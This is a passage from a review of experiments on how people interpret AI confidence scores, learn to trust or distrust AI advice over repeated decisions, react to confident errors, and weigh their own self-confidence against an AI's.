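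By contrast, overconfidence did not measurably reduce trust in the first experiment by Li and colleagues. This may be because participants in the city task saw only one model, while people who use several can compare them. People can also often see for themselves what a picture shows, which makes a confident mistake easier to spot than a wrong guess between two unfamiliar streets. The longer decision times suggest that some people checked the model's work because of the mismatch, which takes effort even when it prevents an error.

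A related experiment suggests that people's opinion of a model is a poor guide to how well they perform with it. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) had people monitor inaccurate image classifiers that assigned low confidence to different kinds of error. When a model assigned low confidence to images of a kind it had never learned to classify, people had a higher opinion of how it worked and decided faster, but they performed worse.

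None of these experiments varied calibration and discrimination independently. Li and colleagues found that moving the average score by ten points in either direction lowered people's accuracy by about 5 points. In the coloured-dots experiment by Li and Steyvers, people were 11 points more accurate with scores that had almost perfect discrimination than with scores that had none. These figures come from different tasks, and the second compares two extremes, so they do not show which property matters more in practice. A direct test would give some people well-calibrated scores and others scores that are ten points too high, and within each group would vary how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

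## Learning what a score is worth over repeated decisions

In the first city-photograph experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, participants never learned which answers were right, so they could not discover that the AI was overconfident. People who use one system for months often see how its answers turn out. They could in principle learn, for example, that answers it scores at 90% are right only 70% of the time, and interpret the score accordingly.

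### Four ways of scoring the same accuracy

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn what an AI's confidence score is worth over repeated decisions. They recruited 200 people online for 50 trials each. In each trial, the participant watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw which colour a simulated AI had picked as the most common and its confidence score, rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was correct and was immediately shown whether it was. Each right judgment earned one cent.

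The AI was right half the time in all four groups, so a participant who always or never believed it would also be right half the time. The groups differed only in how the AI's confidence scores related to whether it was right. The cut-off in the table is the score at which a participant should switch from disbelieving the AI to believing it or, in the last row, from believing it to disbelieving it.

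| AI | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Best cut-off | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 50% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people judged the overconfident and underconfident AIs as accurately as the standard one. They believed 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten, when they also believed 92% of its right ones. The warning Li, Yang and colleagues gave their participants worked less well, since it made people reject good advice along with bad. But the scores in that experiment were also much less informative.

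The reversed AI, whose high scores went with wrong answers, was harder to learn, and people who trusted high scores at first did worse than chance. Li and Steyvers counted anyone who was right on at most 60% of the last 20 trials as a non-learner. With the reversed AI, 44% were non-learners, compared with under 15% in each other group. The true share may be slightly higher, because someone who guessed throughout would have about a 13% chance of being counted as a learner.

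By the end, most non-learners had stopped trusting high scores but had not started to distrust them. They treated the score as meaningless, although it was almost perfectly informative. If the non-learners were right half the time, the learners must have averaged about 84%, close to the other groups.

### A model of the learning

Li and Steyvers describe a person's reading of the score with two quantities, baseline trust (b) and sensitivity to the score (w):

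log-odds(perceived accuracy) = b + w × log-odds(score)

Someone who takes scores at face value has a baseline of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Raising the baseline makes every score look more trustworthy. A sensitivity of 0 means the person ignores the score, and a negative sensitivity means she trusts low scores more than high ones.

After each trial, the person compares her perceived accuracy with the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. She then adjusts both quantities:

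prediction error = outcome − perceived accuracy

new b = b + (learning rate for b) × prediction error

new w = w + (learning rate for w) × prediction error × log-odds(score)

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists devised in the 1970s to explain conditioning. The model allows different learning rates after right and wrong answers.

Across the experiment, people started with an average baseline of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.69. Suppose such a person sees a score of 90% from the overconfident AI, and the answer proves wrong:

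1. The log-odds of 90% are 2.20. Her reading is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12 in log-odds, which is a perceived accuracy of 0.89.
2. The answer is wrong, so her prediction error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89.
3. The estimated learning rates after a wrong answer from this AI are 0.46 for the baseline and 0.05 for sensitivity. Her baseline falls to 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.19, and her sensitivity to 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.59.
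4. The next time she sees 90%, her reading is 0.19 + 0.59 × 2.20 = 1.49 in log-odds, or 0.82.

One error has lowered her reading of a 90% score by 7 percentage points. It has lowered her reading of a 50% score even more, from 65% to 55%, because most of the change was in the baseline, which applies to every score. A correct answer would have raised her reading of a 90% score only from 89% to 92%, because she already expected the AI to be right.

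By trial 50, the average baseline for the overconfident AI had fallen to −1.9, while sensitivity had risen to about 2.8. Someone with those values treats a score of 50% as 13%, 70% as 62% and 90% as 99%. People had therefore learned to dismiss middling scores and to trust high ones even more than before. The score at which the average person began to believe the AI rose from about 30% to about 66%, not far from the best cut-off of 75%.

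The model reproduces the learning curves of all four groups and matches people's judgments on 75% of trials. Li and Steyvers compare that figure with the 50% expected from guessing, but not with the figure for a rival explanation, such as a cut-off that moves after each mistake. In the model, a person who thinks an answer has an 82% chance of being right calls it correct 82% of the time, whereas many people would call it correct every time. If participants became more decisive as they went on, the model's estimate of their sensitivity to the score would rise even if their beliefs had not changed.

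For the overconfident AI, the baseline moved more after wrong answers (a learning rate of 0.46) than after right ones (0.29), which Li and Steyvers take to mean that people lose trust rapidly when they see confident mistakes. But given how they generated the scores, only about one wrong answer in 70 showed a score of 80% or more, and most participants never saw one. Participants mostly learned from wrong answers with scores near 50%. The worked example shows how the rule operates, but the experiment provides little evidence about how people react to a real error at 90%.

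With the reversed AI, learners adjusted their sensitivity to the score about 30 times faster than non-learners did after wrong answers (learning rates of 0.50 and 0.015). Both groups adjusted their baseline at similar rates, so the difference was in how they treated the score. This comparison doesn't explain why some people learned, because the researchers first sorted participants into these groups by how well they had done.

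### Why these scores were easy to learn

The scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Someone who used the best cut-off from the start would have been right 97% of the time. This separation was so sharp that even the "standard" AI was badly calibrated in the usual sense. Its score distributions imply that answers marked 60% were right about 96% of the time. The "overconfident" AI's scores were too high on average, but the answers it marked 90% were almost never wrong.

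Participants therefore only had to find a dividing line, not learn how often the AI was right at each score. Real overconfidence is usually different. The language models in the study by Sun and colleagues, for example, were sometimes wrong even when they claimed 100% confidence. No dividing line can separate the right answers from the wrong ones at that score, so a user has to estimate how often they are right, which takes many more cases. If she wanted to know whether an AI's "90%" answers are right 90% of the time or only 70%, she would still pick the wrong figure about one time in eight after checking 20 of them. She would also need separate evidence for other scores, unless she could assume that the AI exaggerates in a regular way.

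The dots didn't help participants either, because there were equal numbers of each colour. Participants therefore had no useful judgment of their own and could learn only from the score and the outcome. This makes the learning easy to measure, but it leaves out the main decision in AI-assisted work, which is whether to trust the AI or oneself. In the 2025 dots experiment by the same researchers, participants could see real differences between colours and made nearly the best use of the scores. They also found out immediately whether they were right.

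Outcomes often come after a delay and depend on several decisions. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) describes a naval strategy game in which 26 people took advice from one AI on defence and another on attack, and saw their final result after up to seven minutes of play. After a bad game, players often changed the timing of their attacks but not the defensive decisions that had contributed more to the loss. Half of them saw the AIs' confidence scores, but the analysis combines both halves, so the effect of the scores is unknown. The sample is also very small. The study still illustrates how hard it can be to tell which decision caused a bad outcome. The learning model leaves out this difficulty because its user always knows which answer was wrong.

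### Scores shown beside an accuracy figure

A simpler form of feedback is a summary, such as "the AI got 19 of the last 20 right". *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) compared the influence of such a figure with that of confidence scores. In the experiment, 1,224 Mechanical Turk workers each predicted whether 40 participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. It used a judge-advisor design, and the AI's predictions and confidence scores came from conventional machine-learning models. The workers also estimated how likely the model was to be right.

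All participants saw the model's stated accuracy beside each prediction. After 20 cases, they learned how many the model had got right and how many they had got right without its help, but not which ones, and then did 20 more. The experiment varied three figures, each with a low and a high version, which made eight groups. The table shows how much the high version of each figure changed responses in the last 20 cases, in standard deviations.

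| Figure | Low and high versions | Effect on belief that the model is right | Effect on switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 50–80% and 80–100% | 0.56 | 0.04 (not reliable) |
| Stated accuracy | 60% and 90% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Observed accuracy | 55% and 95% | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Higher scores made people say the model was more likely to be right, but did not make them follow it more. The pattern was similar in the first half, before anyone knew the observed accuracy. Higher scores raised belief by about half to three-quarters of a standard deviation and had no reliable effect on switching, whereas higher stated accuracy increased switching. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may have used the score as a starting point when they stated their belief, since both were numbers between 0 and 1. People may also regard accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate.

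The two levels of observed accuracy were 40 points apart, while the midpoints of the two bands of scores were only 25 points apart. The smaller gap between scores can't account for the result. If scores had influenced switching as much per point as observed accuracy did, their effect would have been about 0.47, and the margin of error excludes anything above 0.15.

The range of scores that each person saw matters more. In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, the high group never saw a score below 80% and the low group never saw one above 80%, so the experiment compared people who used a generally confident model with people who used a generally unconfident one. In the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, each person saw scores from 50% to 100% and switched more often when the score was above 80%. People can use scores to tell stronger predictions from weaker ones even if the overall level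 of the scores doesn't affect them. Rechkemmer and Yin measured each person's average switch rate over 20 cases, so their result does not contradict the finding that scores improve trust calibration.

Participants would also have gained little by attending to small differences within a band. Across the 40 cases, the scores of three of the four models correlated only weakly with whether the model was right (0.18 to 0.28). Only the fourth model's scores were clearly informative (0.64).

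Li, Yang and colleagues found the opposite, with people switching more often when the average score was higher. The narrow bands do not explain the difference, because they also gave each person scores from a limited range. However, their participants had no other information about the AI's accuracy, while Rechkemmer and Yin's participants saw its stated accuracy next to every prediction. People may use the general level of the scores as a substitute for an accuracy figure and ignore it when they have one. Because the two studies also differ in task and in many other ways, an experiment could test this explanation by hiding the stated accuracy from half the participants.

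The large effect of observed accuracy is partly due to the on-screen summary, which compared the model's accuracy with the participant's own. Participants averaged only 54% correct on the first 20 cases, so the summary showed half of them a model far better than they were and the other half a model about as good. It was sensible for the first group to switch more often.

Rechkemmer and Yin worry that people relied too much on the accuracy they observed over only 20 cases. That sample is too small for fine distinctions, but it is enough to tell a model that is right 55% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time. If a model's true accuracy were 90%, it would get 11 or fewer right in less than one in 10,000 samples of 20 similar cases. People who were told 90% and then saw 55% therefore had good reason to disregard the stated figure. They seem to have disregarded it, because stated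 accuracy increased switching mainly when observed accuracy was high.

More seriously, a summary can't show which predictions to trust. In the learning model, it gives people a reason to change their baseline but no evidence about how sensitive they should be to the score. Rechkemmer and Yin's supplementary tables are consistent with this, since scores had no more influence on switching after a good summary than after a poor one (p = .71). In the second half, every model was right on 80% of cases, so people who had seen the 55% summary were too suspicious and those who had seen the 95% summary were too trusting.

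### When people rarely learn the outcome

A college that rejects an applicant never finds out how well she would have done. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied how people decide whether to rely on a model when such feedback is limited, again using speed-dating predictions. Participants saw a simulated model's predictions without confidence scores.

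In the first experiment, 301 people began with 20 cases on which, according to a pilot study, most people are confident and give the same answer. The model's predictions matched that answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of the cases, depending on the group. They were correct in 70% of the cases in every group, so the rate of agreement did not indicate the model's accuracy. Participants received no feedback. They then did ten cases on which people are usually unsure, with the same model predictions for every group.

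People switched to the model's answer more often if it had agreed with them more on earlier questions. Switching differed by about half a standard deviation between the highest and lowest levels of agreement, and the effect was similar whether the model's later predictions were right or wrong. People also thought the more agreeable model was more accurate, competent and reliable. Pescetelli and Yeung had proposed that people judge human advisors in much the same way, by whether the advisors agree with them on questions they feel sure about.

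This method works if people are usually right when they feel sure and the model does not make the same mistakes they do. In this experiment, the confident majority was wrong on 6 of the 20 cases. The model that always agreed with the majority repeated all six mistakes, and people trusted it most. The model that agreed least got those six cases right but got six others wrong that the majority got right.

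In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on 50% or 80% of them. Accuracy then affected how much people relied on the model, but how often the model had agreed with them had no overall effect. People who had learned that the model was 80% accurate relied on it slightly less when it had agreed with them often, although this difference could be due to chance.

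This would make some sense, because once you know the model's accuracy, frequent disagreement with it is evidence about your own. If a model is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and agrees with you on 80%, you were right on at least 60%. If it agrees with you on only 50%, you were right on between 30% and 70%. Lu and Yin offer a similar explanation.

The third experiment, with 402 people and no feedback, varied how confident people were when they agreed with the model and when they disagreed with it. Disagreement on confident cases reduced reliance, but only among people who had agreed with the model on other confident cases. Those who had agreed with it mainly where they were unsure relied on it about equally whether or not it contradicted their confident answers. Lu and Yin warn that people who have little confidence in their own judgment may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts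 the few answers they are sure of. This evidence is weaker than that from the first two experiments because the groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, and the researchers excluded about a quarter of the participants to correct this, which partly undoes the random assignment.

Conversation does not seem to make up for missing feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with language models instructed to argue for right or wrong answers. The models gave no confidence scores. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to accept advice from a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and from a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they accepted the right assistant's advice 38% of the time and the wrong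 one's 48% of the time, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of assistant were equally persuasive.

The first of these experiments used GPT-4.5, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. The 123 students who took part received feedback and mostly noticed when their assistant was unreliable. Yet even after the assistant had been wrong in all four previous conversations, it persuaded 61% of them to change their answer in the fifth, on a question they had initially been unsure about.

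Neither Lu and Yin nor Jones and colleagues showed scores, so it remains unknown whether people can learn what a score is worth without feedback. They might partly learn this by noticing high scores on answers they know are wrong. But a user who is confident in a wrong answer would then trust the AI less even though its score was justified.

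## Trust after errors made with high confidence

In Li and Steyvers' learning experiment, the overconfident AI almost never gave a high score to a wrong answer, so its users had little chance to react to a confident error. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) deliberately inserted a run of confident errors and tracked people's behaviour for the rest of the session.

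### A betting game

In each of 60 trials, participants saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and its confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right and bet between 0 and 10 cents on their judgment, then learned the outcome and won or lost their bet. When the researchers tried real trivia, people looked up the answers. To prevent this, the researchers used questions that looked answerable but lacked a key fact, so participants had only the confidence score to guide them.

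In normal trials the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence scores ranged from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. A control group of 39 people had only normal trials. Another group of 30 had ten normal trials, then five in which the AI was wrong with scores between 70% and 100%, then 45 more normal trials.

The control group bet about 7 cents on average, and its judgments were right 89% of the time. The other group bet about 5 cents and was right 78% of the time. If the 78% includes the five errors, they could account for about 7 points of the 11-point gap, since anyone who believed a high score lost those bets.

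Dhuliawala and colleagues also compared people with themselves by means of an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to a person's bets and tests for a sudden step:

bet in trial t = β0 + β1 × t + β2 × (1 if t > 15, otherwise 0) + terms for chance variation

Here β0 is the starting level, β1 is the steady change per trial, and β2 is the step after the errors, estimated at −1.4 cents. The true drop could be larger, because the formula counts the five error trials as "before" and bets may already have been falling during them.

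The bet measures trust indirectly. People bet on their own verdict, so someone who is certain that the AI is wrong can bet 10 cents against it. A low bet means that the person is unsure how to read the score, but the size of the bet also depends on their attitude to risk. Because wins and losses are equal, someone maximizing their average winnings would bet the full 10 cents whenever they thought their verdict was more likely right than wrong. Even the control group bet much less than 10 cents.

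### Confident errors and hesitant right answers

Another group of 40 people saw right answers with scores between 10% and 40% in the five unusual trials. Their bets fell less than those of people who saw confident errors, but the bets were still significantly lower than the control group's. Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that confident errors damage trust more than right answers with low scores do, and they cite research in which people were more forgiving of others who underrated themselves. In the study by Tenney and colleagues, witnesses also lost more credibility from an error if they had been confident. But the group that saw low scores had also just seen the AI give five right answers in a row, which may have improved their opinion of it and limited the fall in their bets.

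The two groups' earnings were much closer. After the unusual trials, the control group gained 5.2 cents per trial, those who had seen right answers with low scores gained 4.2 cents, and those who had seen wrong answers with high scores gained 4.0 cents. In this game, the two faults mislead people equally, since anyone who follows the score loses the bet. In most real work, a low score on a right answer leads the user to make an unnecessary check, while a high score on a wrong answer may lead the user to act on it without checking.

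### From one error to nine

Dhuliawala and colleagues repeated the experiment with one, three, seven and nine confident errors. Each group had 27 to 39 people. Bets and earnings in the table are in cents.

| Confident errors | Step in bets (β2) | Average bet, up to trial 40 | Right verdicts, up to trial 40 | Average bet, after trial 40 | Right verdicts, after trial 40 | Earnings per trial after the errors |
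|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6 | 92% | 6.8 | 92% | 5.3 |
| 1 | −0.5 (not reliable) | 6.2 | 87% | 6.4 | 88% | 4.8 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 84% | 5.9 | 82% | 5.0 |
| 5 | −1.4 | 5.4 | 86% | 5.3 | 90% | 4.0 |
| 7 | −1.2 | 5.5 | 80% | 5.5 | 86% | 3.7 |
| 9 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 72% | 5.8 | 84% | 2.9 |

Bets fell as the number of errors rose to five and then levelled off, but earnings kept falling because people's verdicts got worse. People bet slightly more after nine errors than after five, but they were wrong more often. Many had perhaps learned to read high scores as a sign of a wrong answer, and kept doing so after that stopped being true.

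People in the five-error group kept betting cautiously after their judgment had mostly recovered. After trial 40, 90% of their verdicts were right, compared with 92% in the control group, but they still bet 1.5 cents less per trial. If bets were the same size on right and wrong verdicts, a person who is right 90% of the time would gain an average of 0.8 cents for every cent she bets. The smaller bets would then cost her 1.2 cents per trial, and the slightly worse verdicts only about 0.3 cents.

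Verdicts also improved in the groups with seven and nine errors, while bets barely changed. In the three-error group, however, verdicts were no better after trial 40 than before. Differences of a few points may mean little in groups this small, since three people guessing at random would lower the average of a group of 30 by about 4 points.

The scores also made it unusually easy to return to good judgment. In normal trials, every answer with a score above 55% was right and every answer below 45% was wrong. Someone who believed the AI whenever its score was at least 45% would be right 91% of the time, so the control group was already doing as well as the scores allowed. Answers with a score of 60% were always right, and the expected calibration error was about 0.29 in every group, although Dhuliawala and colleagues call these trials "calibrated". A calibrated AI makes some errors even at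 80%, so its users would see confident errors from the start and might lose less trust after a few more.

### Whether distrust spreads

In another version, 62 people saw a mixture of questions labelled as trivia or maths. The AI's confident errors were all in trivia for half of the participants and all in maths for the other half. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the type of question with the errors and by 0.53 cents, more than half as much, on the other type, although the AI's confidence scores there were as informative as before.

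Experience also appears to matter in statistical models of the bets. A model that used only the current score was off by 2.9 cents on average, hardly better than the 3.2 cents for a model that predicted the same bet every time. Adding the person's history cut the error to 2.0 cents. The best predictor was the person's average previous bet, but that average reflects temperament as well as trust, because some people bet more from the beginning.

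### Whether an admitted doubt protects trust

The control group in the betting game saw about 18 wrong answers, all with scores of 55% or less, and its bets rose. These errors did not reduce people's trust in the scores, as distinct from their trust in the answers, because those who followed the low scores expected the errors and could win money by betting against the AI.

In a 2025 study, Harris and colleagues measured something closer to trust in the answers. In each of five trials, 130 people had 18 seconds to check an image classifier's labels for 15 pictures of animals. Each trial had five wrong labels. Every wrong label had a yellow border, which meant confidence below 80%, and every right one had a green border. Participants started with a $5 bonus and lost 25 cents for each label that was wrong at the end.

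A user who corrected only the pictures with yellow labels would have made no mistakes. Yet participants' willingness to rely on the model averaged about 3.6 on a seven-point scale, below the midpoint. Some called the model reliable because it flagged its errors, while others called it unreliable because of those errors. One person noticed that only yellow labels were wrong but wrote, "I ended up checking all the pictures anyway." Checking them all was reasonable with so few trials, since even 50 green labels without a mistake are compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%, and glancing at a picture of a dog takes little effort.

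The experiment compared errors on cats and dogs with errors on animals the model had never learned to classify, so it had no group with confident errors and can't show whether the yellow borders preserved any trust. The earlier comparison by Capiola and colleagues is more relevant because participants trusted inaccurate models least when the models' confidence was high.

In June 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues tested the question on a much larger sample for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). They showed 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Most saw an indication of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage (85% or 30%). Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated their trust again.

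Trust fell by 1.42 points on average when the answer proved wrong and rose by 0.45 when it proved right. Confidence had a far smaller effect. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after high confidence and by 0.41 after low confidence. Warren and colleagues report that trust fell most after confident wrong answers, but the interaction between confidence and correctness explained only about 0.1% of the variation. People had also been more favourable to confident answers beforehand, which left more room for a drop.

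The same researchers interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29, who imagined reacting more strongly than the participants in the experiment did. One said he would be "very mad" about a confident error and would probably not use AI again, while another thought a low score would have prepared him for the mistake. The interviewees may have exaggerated, but the participants in the experiment may have reacted mildly because they had not acted on the answer and had nothing to lose.

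Showing an AI's uncertainty can also reduce trust in it when it is right. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists checked whether pills in a photograph matched a prescription, with advice from a neural network. Half saw a chart of the network's certainty, and all rated their trust after each of 100 trials. In the 22 trials where the network correctly rejected a wrong drug, trust rose among pharmacists without the chart but fell among those with it. The chart showed considerable uncertainty in 16 of these trials.

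### How long the damage lasts and how to repair it

Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of trust long-term, but a session took 6.7 minutes on average, so the 45 trials after the errors lasted about five minutes. They note that longer gaps between uses might weaken the effect. Participants had to continue the game, but a user who gives up on an AI never sees it improve, so gaps might also make the loss of trust permanent.

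The newer experiments also can't show how long distrust lasts, because Warren and colleagues showed each person a single answer and the pharmacists finished their 100 trials within an hour. But the pharmacists' ratings do show that people can lose more trust after errors without ending up with less. The network twice approved a wrong drug, apparently with high certainty, and trust then fell further among the pharmacists who saw the chart than among those who didn't. Their trust also rose more after each of the 60 correct approvals. They ended the session with higher trust than the others, although the evidence for this is weak (p = .04 in a one-sided test, with 15 people per group).

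Continued use can thus rebuild trust in an AI that still makes some errors, but in the betting game, 45 normal trials did not bring bets back up after five confident errors. Pareek (2024) observes that higher accuracy often doesn't restore trust to its old level, and that it can't help users who lack the expertise to notice it. Trust also does not always decline. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, it fell over one series of cases but stayed fairly steady over another.

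Explanations may help trust recover faster. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment with 38 people in which a robot did something that broke their trust. By the end, average trust had returned almost to its earlier level among those who received an explanation (7.89), but was 6.21 among the others. The robot gave no confidence scores. A persuasive explanation could also restore trust in a system that still has the same fault, so a better test would measure whether people later follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a suitable procedure, in which people answer alone, see the AI's prediction and confidence score, decide, learn the outcome and then rate their trust.

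### Sound inference or overreaction

Trust can fall more after an error than it rises after a success even when people aren't overreacting. Kim and colleagues call the larger fall a negativity bias, but the pharmacists' network was right 82% of the time, so an error was far more surprising than a success. In Li and Steyvers's learning model, someone who expects 82% accuracy adjusts that expectation more than four times as much after an error as after a success, even with equal learning rates.

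A single error on an answer given with 90% confidence is weak evidence that the AI is overconfident. Such an error is three times as likely if the AI's "90%" answers are right only 70% of the time as it is if the score is accurate. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of such overconfidence should raise that estimate to 43% after the error. Five consecutive errors with scores averaging 85% are much stronger evidence, because accurate scores would produce such a run only about once in 13,000 times, so participants in the betting game were right to conclude that something had gone wrong.

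Whether participants should have stayed suspicious depends on what they thought the fault was. By the end, a typical participant in the five-error group had seen about 19 answers with scores of 70% or more, and 14 of them were right. If she gave every trial equal weight, she would put the accuracy of such answers at 74%. If she noticed that all the errors came together and that the last dozen of these answers were right, she could reasonably conclude that the fault had ended. Distrust also spread from maths to trivia, which makes sense if one faulty process produces both sets of scores, but participants had no way to know whether it did.

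Neither belief justified a smaller bet, at least for someone trying to maximise her winnings, because 74% is still well above half. In that respect people did overreact. Outside the game, the equivalent of a smaller bet is often an extra check, which can prevent a loss. If a check always reveals an error, it is worthwhile when

cost of an error × chance that the answer is wrong > cost of a check

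If an AI's answers are right 90% of the time, a user should check them when an error would be more than 10 times as bad as the trouble of checking. If they are right 74% of the time, the threshold falls to about 4 times. A pharmacist should check in both cases, because giving the wrong drug is far worse than having to take a second look. Someone asking how often to water a houseplant might check in neither case.

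## How people's confidence in themselves shapes reliance

A user who has lost trust in an AI may still follow its advice if she trusts her own judgment even less. To predict how people will use a confidence score, researchers therefore also need to know how confident those people are in themselves.

### The confidence gap

The confidence gap is the AI's displayed score minus the person's self-confidence. If the AI displays 80%, the gap is +20 percentage points for someone who is 60% sure and −15 points for someone who is 95% sure. If both numbers are accurate and there are two possible answers, the person should follow the AI when the gap is positive and keep their own answer when it is negative.

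Overconfidence on either side distorts the gap:

displayed gap = real gap + AI's overconfidence − person's overconfidence

Suppose a person follows an AI only when its displayed confidence is higher than her own. The AI is right 75% of the time and she is right 65% of the time, but she is 80% sure of her answer. If the AI shows an accurate 75%, she keeps her answer even though the AI is more likely to be right. If the AI is also overconfident by 15 points and shows 90%, she follows it. Equal amounts of overconfidence cancel out, so correcting only one side can make decisions worse. This may be one reason why exaggerated advice improved decisions in the experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues.

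Self-confidence is easier to measure than to change. People tend to be sure of themselves on easy cases and on subjects they know well, and in both situations they have good reason to ignore advice. So even if confident people switch to the AI's answer less often, making someone more confident might not make her switch less. An experiment would have to change people's confidence at random to show that it does.

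### Inferring reliance without a first answer

Many AI systems in use show their advice together with the question, so nobody records what the user would have answered alone or how sure they would have been. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, built a statistical model to infer both. They used the same noisy-image task and three levels of classifier as the later experiment by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues. Sixty people alternated between blocks of images with and without advice.

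From the blocks without advice, the model estimates each person's ability and each image's difficulty:

log-odds(θ) = s × ability − difficulty

Here θ is the chance that the person gets the image right alone, and s is how sharply the image separates able people from less able ones. The model also estimates whether her confidence would have been low, medium or high. In the blocks with advice, it assumes that a person who would have agreed with the AI keeps her answer, and that otherwise she switches with probability α. When the AI is right, this gives

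chance of a right final answer = θ + (1 − θ) × α

If someone would get 60% of a set of images right alone and gets 80% right when shown correct advice, α must be 0.5.

The model has 36 values of α, one for each combination of three levels of self-confidence, four bands of AI confidence and three classifiers. It does not calculate the confidence gap, because a level such as "medium" can't be subtracted from a numeric score. But α can vary with the AI's confidence, the person's own, or both. Tejeda and colleagues inferred that people were more likely to accept the AI's answer when they were unsure and the AI was highly confident. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a review, also reports that the confidence gap influences reliance.

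Another 75 people gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and the model's estimates closely matched how they actually switched. Tejeda and colleagues conclude that people used the advice quite effectively. However, the images determined how confident people were, and a noisier image makes people less sure while also giving them less evidence for their answer. The estimates therefore describe when people switch, but not what would happen if their self-confidence changed on the same image.

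### Confident people switch less

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this relationship in a small study, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles, each with a missing panel to work out. Participants answered each puzzle and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw an answer, without a confidence score, from either Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a language model from early 2025) or a neural network called DCNet.

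Each extra point of initial confidence multiplied the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). For example, if people with a confidence of 3 switched half the time, those at 1 would switch about 75% of the time and those at 5 about 25%.

Much of that confidence was probably misplaced. Participants' average confidence was 3.66, but they were right on only 37% of the puzzles before they saw the AI's answer. The researchers told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but seeing its answers raised their accuracy only to 50%. If the 76% held for these puzzles, participants should have switched to the AI's answers far more often. The odds ratio comes from an exploratory analysis and shows only a correlation, because Cohen and colleagues did not try to change anyone's confidence.

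### Well-founded self-confidence and appropriate reliance

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, asked whether people rely on AI more appropriately when their self-confidence matches their accuracy. In the first of three studies, 94 people each judged 20 incomes from the census data Zhang and colleagues used. For each one, they gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw a conventional statistical model's answer, and then made a final decision. The model was right on nine of the ten cases where its confidence score was high (90% on average) and six of the ten where it was low (60% on average).

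People with a larger expected calibration error in their own confidence had higher rates of both under-reliance (a correlation of 0.40) and over-reliance (0.34). But Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, and every wrong final answer after right advice as under-reliance, so the two rates are a person's error rates on the AI's 5 wrong answers and on its 15 right ones. Someone who is bad at the task will have high error rates on both, and will also tend to have a high calibration error unless their confidence is as low as their accuracy. The correlations could therefore reflect differences in skill.

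Twenty answers are also too few to measure one person's calibration well. If the answers fell evenly into five bins, a perfectly calibrated person would still show an expected calibration error of about 0.16 by chance.

Ma and colleagues also looked at individual decisions in which the person and the AI first disagreed. People's final answers were wrong more often when they had first been confident but wrong, or unsure but right, than when their confidence had matched whether they were right. This fits the pattern in the puzzle study, where confident people kept their answers and unsure people switched.

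Fifty participants saw the model's confidence scores and 44 did not. The scores did not reliably change participants' accuracy or how well their confidence matched it. Participants who saw the scores made more errors when the AI was right and fewer when it was wrong, so they apparently followed it less overall. The researchers had planned the sample to detect a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, or about 7 percentage points of accuracy if people varied as much as in the third study, so a smaller benefit could easily have gone undetected.

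### Three ways to correct self-confidence

In their second study, Ma and colleagues randomly assigned 241 people to a control group or to one of three methods for correcting their confidence. The participants judged incomes without AI.

| Method | What participants did | Accuracy compared with control | Calibration error compared with control | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think the opposite | Wrote which facts spoke against their answer and why it might be wrong | Higher | Lower | More demanding |
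| Bet | Staked up to 10 coins on each answer | Higher | No reliable difference | About the same |
| Feedback | First did 20 extra cases, learned the right answers, and saw how their confidence compared with their accuracy | Higher | Lower | About the same, but took longer |

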